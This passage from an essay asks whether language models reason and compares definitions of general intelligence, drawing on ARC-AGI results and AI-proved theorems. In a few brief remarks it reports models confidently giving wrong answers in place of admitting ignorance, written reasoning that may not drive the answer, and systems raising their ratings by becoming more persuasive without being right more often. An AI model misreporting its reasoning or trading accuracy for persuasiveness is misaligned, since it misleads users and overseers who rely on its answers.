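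If the questions were known in advance, a machine would need to store only those answers. Shieber therefore treats the test as a random sample of all possible conversations. If a machine could handle fewer than half of them, its chance of doing well in more than 75 out of 100 random ones would be below about one in 500. Doing that well is therefore strong evidence that the machine could handle at least half of all possible conversations, and a table covering that many would be impossibly large.

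So no real language model is Block's machine. A model that can talk sensibly about almost anything must work out most of its replies from something far smaller than a table of them. For example, a table of sums for all pairs of 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, while a program that carries digits as children learn to at school takes a few lines.

However, a short program can also be narrow. An addition program might carry correctly only up to ten digits, or only when the sum is in a familiar layout. Block mentions Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to words such as "father" and turning "me" into "you". It was far too small to contain a table of conversations, and it fooled people in short exchanges, but Block calls it "totally without intelligence". The reply from size therefore proves that a model has compressed methods, but not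 how general those methods are.

It also doesn't apply to a fixed list of questions. The answers to a published test of 1,000 problems would fit on any phone, and so would the proof of one theorem. Finding out whether a particular result was stored still requires variant tests and literature audits.

Shieber explains the underlying disagreement with two comparisons. Some philosophers think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so someone can have the symptoms without the illness. Others think it is like fluency in Italian, since nobody could speak perfect Italian for an hour while only pretending to be fluent. Block belongs to the first group. Shieber's calculation shows that a conversation of ordinary length would expose at least one hidden cause, a stored table, though it doesn't prove Block wrong about what intelligence is. The way an answer is produced can therefore matter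 and still be detectable through tests of behaviour.

### Parrots and approximate retrieval

Modern critics rarely claim that a language model is a lookup table. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots". *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) explains that a parrot repeats and perhaps recombines sounds it has heard, without understanding them. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) takes the phrase to highlight two limits. A model can remix and build on its training data but inherits the data's gaps, and it produces answers without determining whether they are right.

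The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what models do as "approximate retrieval". A language model rebuilds something like its training text one word at a time, so the result may match no existing document, whereas a database returns a record exactly as stored. Both phrases allow for new sentences, so the reply from size refutes neither.

It is hard to decide how approximate "approximate retrieval" can be. A model that recites a proof with the variable names changed is clearly retrieving it. A model that applies the slope formula to new numbers has retrieved a method, and so has a pupil who does the same. If the phrase also covers taking Stepanov's method and finding a substitute for multiplicity among the whole numbers, it covers most of mathematics and is no longer a criticism. The phrase has a definite meaning only if it implies that a model's success will drop sharply as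 problems get further from anything in its training text. The altered riddles support that prediction for quick answers, but the results on First Proof's unpublished problems count against it for models that reason at length.

### Two papers on the same facts

Floridi and colleagues (December 2025) and Kempt and Lavie (January 2026) both accept that a reasoning model predicts tokens, that it learned from human examples of reasoning, and that it has no experience of the physical world. They disagree about whether such a model reasons.

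Floridi and colleagues concentrate on abduction, or inferring a likely explanation from what one observes. If a user asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then name the battery as the likelier cause. A mechanic might say the same after weighing the two. According to the paper, the model produced the kind of text that such weighing usually leads to, without doing any weighing. It generates hypotheses but does not test them against reality. A reasoning model's hidden steps don't change this, because the model produces them by predicting tokens too.

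Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they say it can be "purely behavioral". A reasoning model writes down a step, uses it to find the next one and sometimes goes back to correct a mistake, whereas a parrot learns nothing from what it has just said. They grant that the parrot was a good comparison for earlier models and that the newer models' reasoning is still brittle. But they point out that children also learn to reason by imitating others, and that most people do not usually reason like Aristotle or Newton.

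Floridi and colleagues rely too much on the fact that models predict tokens, which describes a model's output but not how the model computes it. When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the predicted word changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", so the prediction depended on an intermediate fact, as it would in an inference. Floridi and colleagues also attribute a model's successes to examples it may have seen and its failures to a lack of understanding, which makes it hard to say what evidence would change their minds. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against their clearest prediction, that models will falter on truly novel problems and complex logical ones.

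The second paper has a different weakness. If reasoning were purely a matter of behaviour, Block's machine would be reasoning. The words "one's own intellectual capacity" exclude the machine, but whether a system meets that condition depends on what happens inside it, and the written steps may not show this. Kempt and Lavie themselves mention an experiment in which a model did just as well when meaningless filler tokens replaced its written reasoning. In such a case, the written reasoning is not what solves the problem.

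In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the earlier steps found. A correct answer alone doesn't show that such a search took place, so they suggest also checking whether each written step is correct and whether the model relied on it. To check reliance, a researcher changes a step that should matter and sees whether the answer changes. For instance, in the proof that *n*⁵ − *n* is divisible by 30, one could change the final 5 to a 6 in the line *n*² + 1 = (*n* − 2)(*n* + 2) + 5. A model that was relying on this line should point out the error or fail to prove divisibility by 5. If it reaches the same conclusion without comment, the conclusion didn't depend on that line.

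Nwadike and colleagues cite studies in which substantially changing the written steps often left the answer unchanged, so this is a real problem. Lean doesn't solve it, because it checks only whether the steps are correct. Still, the test lets researchers study part of a philosophical dispute by experiment.

### If recombination disqualifies AI

Turing's remark about the seed planted by teaching is an early form of what could be called the parity argument, that people and machines should have to meet the same standard. The history of discovery suggests that most human discoveries also recombine earlier work. If recombination shows that an AI system isn't intelligent, it also shows that Swanson wasn't intelligent when he connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, and that Poincaré wasn't when he had his insight on the bluff. Hardly anyone would accept that, so recombination can't disqualify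 the machine.

This is a good argument against the insight claim, but it doesn't prove that AI systems are intelligent. Jones made the same moves as the grandmasters, but it would be a mistake to conclude that he thought as they did. A critic can agree that the discoveries are alike and still say that people reach them differently. The critic then has to say what people do differently and give some reason to think they do it.

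Another response is to require the capacity to form new concepts and say that people have it, even if most never use it. Block points out that a paralysed person can still have the capacity to act intelligently. But the main evidence that an ordinary scientist could have changed a concept is that a few other people have done so. If their success counts as evidence about everyone, one model's success should count as evidence about others of the same design. Whether any model has succeeded in this way may depend on how mathematicians judge the Riemann proof.

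### Four proposed differences

Critics have suggested that people, unlike AI systems, choose their own problems, learn from little data, understand their results and know when a method is failing. All of these except understanding can be measured by performance. Understanding can be measured in part, but the claim that AI systems lack it is also partly about how answers are produced.

People posed all the famous problems that models solved in 2026. To find out whether models can also choose good problems, one could mix their suggestions with human ones, ask specialists to rank them without knowing the source of each, and later count how many of each kind led to further work. The result wouldn't show whether solving a problem takes thought, since doctoral students get full credit for answering questions that their supervisors chose.

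Turing compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel, with one idea setting off others as one neutron sets off more neutrons. If each idea prompts 0.9 further ideas on average, a single idea leads to a total of about ten, counting itself, before the process dies out. At 1.1, the number of new ideas keeps growing, and the fiftieth round alone produces about 117. Turing thought most human minds were below the critical point, and he asked whether a machine could be above it. An argument by OpenAI's model led to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within six weeks, but it was Alpöge who recognised what the argument could be used for.

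Language models train on far more language than a person could hear in a lifetime. Someone who listened to speech at 200 words a minute, day and night for 80 years, would hear about 8.4 billion words. DeepSeek trained a recent model on 33 trillion tokens, thousands of times as many. Some definitions of general intelligence centre on how much practice a system needs to learn a new skill, which can be measured.

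How much practice a model has had is also a clue to how it produces an answer. Nwadike and colleagues imagine a model that has seen three school problems of a certain type. Solving a fourth may still require reasoning, but after 10,000 the model may only need to apply a familiar pattern. Pattern matching is a plausible explanation for school mathematics, but much less so for the unit distance problem, because there weren't 10,000 similar disproofs to learn from.

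An oral examination can test much of what people mean by understanding. Turing noted that examiners already use one to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Suppose a system has given the chessboard proof that 2 × 1 tiles can't cover an 8 × 8 floor with two diagonally opposite corners missing. The examiner asks what happens if the missing corners are at the two ends of one row instead. A system that had only memorised the proof might call this impossible too. A system that understood the proof would notice that it no longer applies, because 31 squares of each colour remain. It could cover the shortened row with three tiles and each of the seven other rows with four.

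No examination can show whether the system experiences understanding. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that a machine would not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same applies to other people. We normally judge other people by what they say and do. Whether a machine feels anything would not change which problems it can solve, though someone may reasonably care about the answer.

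On the last difference, Floridi and colleagues write that a model "does not know what it does not know" and tends to offer an explanation even when none is justified. One can measure this by counting how often a system gives a wrong answer when it should have given none. Aletheia's own checker let through answers to only 212 of the 700 Erdős problems, but at least 137 of those answers were wrong. Aletheia could hold back some bad answers, but not nearly enough for anyone to rely on it unchecked. People misjudge their own arguments too, as Saccheri did with non-Euclidean geometry.

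A model that can run Lean has a much better way to find its mistakes. Floridi and colleagues say that if a model needs other systems to validate its hypotheses, this only proves their point. That is a fair judgement of the model alone but a less convincing one of the whole system, since human mathematicians also depend on referees and colleagues to catch their errors. In most other fields, no program can check every step of an argument, so a system depends far more on its own ability to tell when it is wrong.

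## What definitions of general intelligence measure

Two people can agree about everything an AI system has done and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, because they define the term differently. One way to compare definitions is to apply them to an imaginary "pure recombiner", a system that can adapt and combine any published methods but never forms a new concept. It would qualify under most well-known definitions. Under the main exception, whether it qualifies depends on how much it had to be taught first.

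### Success in every computable environment

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most mathematical of these definitions in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They treat intelligence as the ability to reach goals in many kinds of environment, and measure it with the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything observed so far. Υ(π) is its intelligence.
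- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

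An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about one in a billion. If the rules of chess take 5,000 bits, perfect chess adds no more than about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁵ to the score, Υ. An environment that rewards a correct proof of a famous conjecture would also have a tiny weight. Proving the theorems of 2026 therefore adds almost nothing to Υ directly, although it may be evidence that a system would also do well in simpler environments.

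The formula contains no term for where a skill came from. Two agents that always act alike get the same score, even if one reasons and the other looks up its actions in a table, as Block's machine does. A large enough table could score arbitrarily close to the maximum, because a finite number of simple environments carry nearly all the weight. The pure recombiner also scores well wherever known methods work, whether or not it has invented anything.

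The agent with the highest possible score is Hutter's AIXI. It considers every program that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to shorter ones, and picks the action with the best expected reward. No real computer could do this. AIXI's method is already published, but the programs it considers include theories that nobody has thought of, so whether it only applies known work depends on whether one looks at the method or the theories.

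The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects this weighting. The objection is strong if the aim is to judge usefulness, because the program describing a hospital would be extremely long, so running a hospital well would add almost nothing to the score.

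The universal intelligence measure also can't be computed exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by generating random programs, using them as environments and averaging the rewards that learning algorithms collected. The measure has no threshold above which an agent counts as general. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describe a continuum of machine intelligence with the measure's theoretical ideal at the far end. On that view, human level is one region of the continuum, and someone still has to decide where "general" begins.

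### Skill for a given amount of practice

François Chollet starts from the objection that a developer can buy skill. With unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, a system can score highly on any number of tasks and still generalise very little. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. For a single task and level of skill, the core of his formula is

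G / (P + E)

G is the generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution the system has to work out beyond its training examples. P is priors, the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is experience, the relevant information it picked up while learning. The full definition averages over many tasks and possible courses of training, and gives more weight to tasks that matter more.

Suppose two systems each solve 80 out of 100 new puzzles. On a common scale, the puzzles have G = 0.6 and both systems have P = 0.2. The first practised on a few examples, so E = 0.1, and the second on millions, so E = 1. Their results are

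0.6 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2 and 0.6 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.5.

By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent, although an ordinary test would rank the two equal. If the second system's practice had included the test puzzles with their answers, G would be zero, and so would its intelligence score, however many puzzles it got right. Under Chollet's definition, recall therefore adds nothing to the score, but recombination can add a lot, because a person or program that has only the separate methods still has to work out how they fit together.

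Chollet's formula would give a lower score to a pure recombiner that had read almost everything ever published, because that reading would count towards P or E. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, notes that Chollet's is hard to satisfy by accumulating training data, because it compares the system with an ordinary person facing a new puzzle. However, the formula counts only information relevant to the task. Most of the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used would be irrelevant to any one puzzle, so the penalty is smaller than the total suggests. Nobody can calculate the penalty for a commercial model, because P and E depend on shortest programs, as K does, and the companies keep their training data secret.

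Ranking AI systems by efficiency could give a very different order from ranking them by performance. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand of Chollet's puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model scored 44%. The best commercial models score more than twice as high, and Vakde's model would be useless for conversation, but it learned from a tiny fraction of the data they used.

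### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed his puzzles to make the definition testable. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules involve only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that P is similar for all human solvers. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules. In ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, the solver plays short games without instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal.

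| Test | People | Best AI score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 64% on average | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Some people solved each puzzle | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Some people solved each game | 100% |

The AI scores come from *Results*, the scoreboard of ARC Prize, which runs the tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 holds or shares all three records. The human average for ARC-AGI-1 comes from a 2024 study by LeGris and colleagues, who used that test's public evaluation puzzles.

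ARC-AGI-3 is the closest of the three to the definition because its score depends on how many actions a player needs, and each action is a unit of experience with the game. To set a baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This baseline is demanding because it excludes everyone who didn't finish the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

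In March the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one series of runs, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, even once AI could finish the games.

These results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second harness uses the provider's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to compress long conversations.

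| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |

The newer models show the same gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% in the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed under the standard conditions, and those conditions are the fairest way to compare companies. But a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also struggle, so the second harness, which keeps the model's reasoning, is probably the better guide to how well the model can learn a game. OpenAI's July article had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, scored 13.3% on the public games,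 and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning.

People are still far cheaper than the highest-scoring AI systems. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 for the best GPT-6 Astra run would have bought about 1,470 human attempts. Cheaper systems score almost as well, though. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open model without internet access. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 in 12 hours on four modest graphics cards, and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on one larger card. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tried short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. A year earlier, the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition had scored 24%, at about 20 cents per puzzle.

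### Fast learning or earlier practice?

The number of actions a model takes in a game measures only the last part of its experience. If a developer first trains the model on thousands of similar games, that practice is part of E, the experience term in Chollet's definition of intelligence, but it isn't counted in the score.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a dispute over how far Claude Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 extend to other puzzles. The model scored 30.2% on the benchmark in July, nearly four times the previous record, and Anthropic had developed it after the format became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, where it improved on its predecessor by much less. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older model on one that combined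 rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on data from the same genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a weak result on one game could be chance and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Ning later agreed that the gains extended beyond one benchmark, though they were far smaller than ARC-AGI-3 suggested.

That dispute was about a model that scored 30%. The scores near 100% came later, and are strong evidence that current models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, but weaker evidence that they satisfy Chollet's definition, because nobody outside the companies knows how much the models practised beforehand. Frieder's agents, at least, were not trained on the test games themselves, and learned each one only through their context and notes.

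Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can do more than recombine known concepts. Vakde says that every concept needed for ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles also appears in its training puzzles, so a solver only has to combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways. The organisers evidently see this limit too. Faisal reports that they plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and aim it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones.

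ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said of GPT-6 Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI," because the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure a talent for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

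### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and measures what a system can do now, however it learned. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The components come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities based on decades of test results. There are ten, each worth 10% of the total:

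- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities that appear in the classification of human abilities, such as smell, touch and movement. A robot's skills in these areas would therefore not raise its score.

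General knowledge and memory retrieval make up a fifth of the total score under this definition, on the reasonable ground that an educated adult knows things and can recall them. A critic who calls a model "just retrieval" is describing part of what the test rewards. Retrieval also has to be accurate, and the newest models are still weak at this. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that when GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort, couldn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of saying that it didn't know.

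GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics because the test covers only the mathematics expected of an educated adult, so the theorems AI has proved since then, including the Riemann hypothesis, add nothing to that component. GPT-5 got zero for storing new long-term memories because its weights did not change as people used it.

A system that only recombines existing work could in principle score 100%, because well-educated adults rarely invent concepts. It would need to see, hear, work quickly and remember what it learned last week, but none of those abilities requires new ideas. The more common objections concern how the scores are added up. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories still gets nine points for speed, and he doubts that anything unable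 to retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent. He says many models use long inputs or document searches to "fake persistence".

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise weak abilities more and more heavily. If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, its ordinary average is 50%, its geometric mean (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1) is 30%, and its harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals) is 18%. A single zero reduces both the geometric and harmonic means to zero. This fits the idea that general intelligence has no disabling gaps, but it can give a very capable system the same score as one that can do nothing.

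### Levels of performance and breadth

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed judging systems by performance and generality separately. Its *Levels of AGI* framework has five levels above "No AI". An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top 10% and a "virtuoso" the top 1%, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow form, which covers a clearly defined set of tasks, and a general form, which covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A chess program, for example, can be superhuman and narrow. Under the framework, the chatbots of 2023 counted as emerging AGI.

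Under the framework, a definition of AGI should concern capabilities rather than processes, so a system that only recombines known methods could reach any level at which those methods are enough. The top level requires outperforming everyone, and recombination might not be enough if that includes the people who invent theories. Because the levels alone don't specify which tasks to test, DeepMind's later paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets out the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

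Rating performance and generality separately makes it easier to describe the systems of 2026. They are plainly at or above the virtuoso level at proving theorems, but that rating covers only their performance in mathematics. Under the framework, their generality depends on how well they do at everything else.

### Cleverness or intelligence

Terence Tao wrote in December 2025 that he doubted current tools could achieve genuine AGI, but that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. He meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. Those means might be random, brute-force, fallible, or traceable to similar tricks in the training data, so he would not call them the product of true intelligence. He compared this cleverness to a magic trick that loses its wonder once one knows how it works. He thought that cleverness and intelligence tend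 to go together in people but not in AI.

Tao also expected cleverness to achieve most when strict checking could filter out the failures. Evidence from the next year supports him, since the most ambitious proofs of 2026 came with Lean code. His reasons for withholding the word "intelligence" have less consistent support. Brute force can't fully explain the October results if a typical proof used only a few hours of computing. His point about traceable tricks still applies to many of those results, but it also applies to mathematicians who, as Sauer said, reuse a few favourite tricks throughout their careers. Tao's verdict depends partly on how a system reaches its answers, so a system that only recombines existing work would fail his test but pass DeepMind's.

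Two months later, in a comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind or superiority to all humans, because no person meets the first two conditions and a mind quite unlike ours could still be intelligent. They want to judge machines as we judge other people, by what they say and do. They also argue that a system that ends up with a skill can count as intelligent even if it needed more examples than a child to learn it, which directly contradicts Chollet's approach.

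Tao could agree with Chen and colleagues on nearly every fact about the models of early 2026, but they disagree about whether the source of a skill matters once the skill is broad enough. Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument about recombination, since they explicitly do not require revolutionary discovery, a standard that would exclude nearly everyone. Their argument about breadth is weaker. Much of their evidence came from conversation, examinations, competition mathematics and programming, and the last three usually have an answer key or a test that a computer can run. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

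According to the same comparison of definitions, neither Chollet's nor Hendrycks's specifies whether success on request is enough or whether a generally intelligent system should also set its own goals. Somebody chose the problem for each of OpenAI's and Anthropic's best-known proofs, so a reader who thinks initiative is essential could accept every result of 2026 and still not count them as general intelligence.

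### Many branches, one kind of task

The October results covered number theory, geometry, logic, group theory, theoretical computer science and other fields. These fields differ so much that a specialist in one may be unable to read a paper in another. The range is very broad by human standards, since hardly any human mathematician could contribute to all of them.

But the tasks are alike in other ways. Each has a precise question, everything needed to answer it fits into text, and a correct answer stays correct. Most importantly, an answer can be checked without waiting to see what happens. Reinforcement learning and making many attempts both depend on such a check. If all the branches share this advantage, success in twenty of them is weak evidence of success on a task that lacks it.

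ARC-AGI-3 adds less independent evidence than one might expect. Faisal reports that its organisers think the games and the recent proofs draw on the same abilities: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. The games do show that these abilities extend beyond written mathematics. But success in the games, like success in a proof, can be checked, because the software detects when a player has finished a level. A developer could also generate thousands of similar games for training.

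First Proof is a better comparison because experts rather than a program graded its written proofs. The best systems did well there in October, so strong mathematical performance doesn't depend on a formal certificate. But the referees criticised GPT-6 Astra's citations more often than its proofs. Giving proper credit requires judging what a reader needs to know and where each idea came from, and no program can certify that the credit is right. Clear exposition also requires this kind of judgement, and Alpöge thought the written version of the Riemann proof was too poor to post.

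This comparison is informative because the subject and the systems are the same, and only the kind of task differs. But human authors also omit citations and write badly, and First Proof had no human papers graded in the same way. A developer who rewarded a model for correct proofs may not have rewarded it for good references, in which case different training could fix the problem. The result suggests that skill at uncheckable tasks lags behind skill at checkable ones, but not that it has stopped improving.

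Outside mathematics, one of the few current measures that relies on human judgement is Artificial Analysis's test of interactive 3D scenes, which models build and people rate. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 1,318 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 1,271. If the points work like chess ratings, people would prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time. The ratings show that models can produce open-ended work and that people prefer some models' work to others'. The test ranks models only against each other, so it doesn't show how either model compares with a professional designer.

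Human raters can miss borrowed ideas, as Gupta and Pruthi showed with older models' research proposals. In a field where answers can't be checked, a system can also raise its ratings by becoming more persuasive without being right more often. The only way to tell whether it has become more accurate or just more persuasive is to wait for results, as Swanson had to with fish oil.

A stronger test of generality would use decisions whose outcomes become known only later. Researchers could give models and experienced professionals the same files on, say, proposed drug trials or failing bridges, record what each recommends, and score the recommendations after a year or two. The files would have to be recent enough that no outcome was in the models' training data. A model that matched the professionals across many such fields would meet DeepMind's standard for general competence in them, whether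 or not it had formed a concept of its own. If a model fell well short but could still prove theorems, a good explanation would be that mathematical work can be checked.
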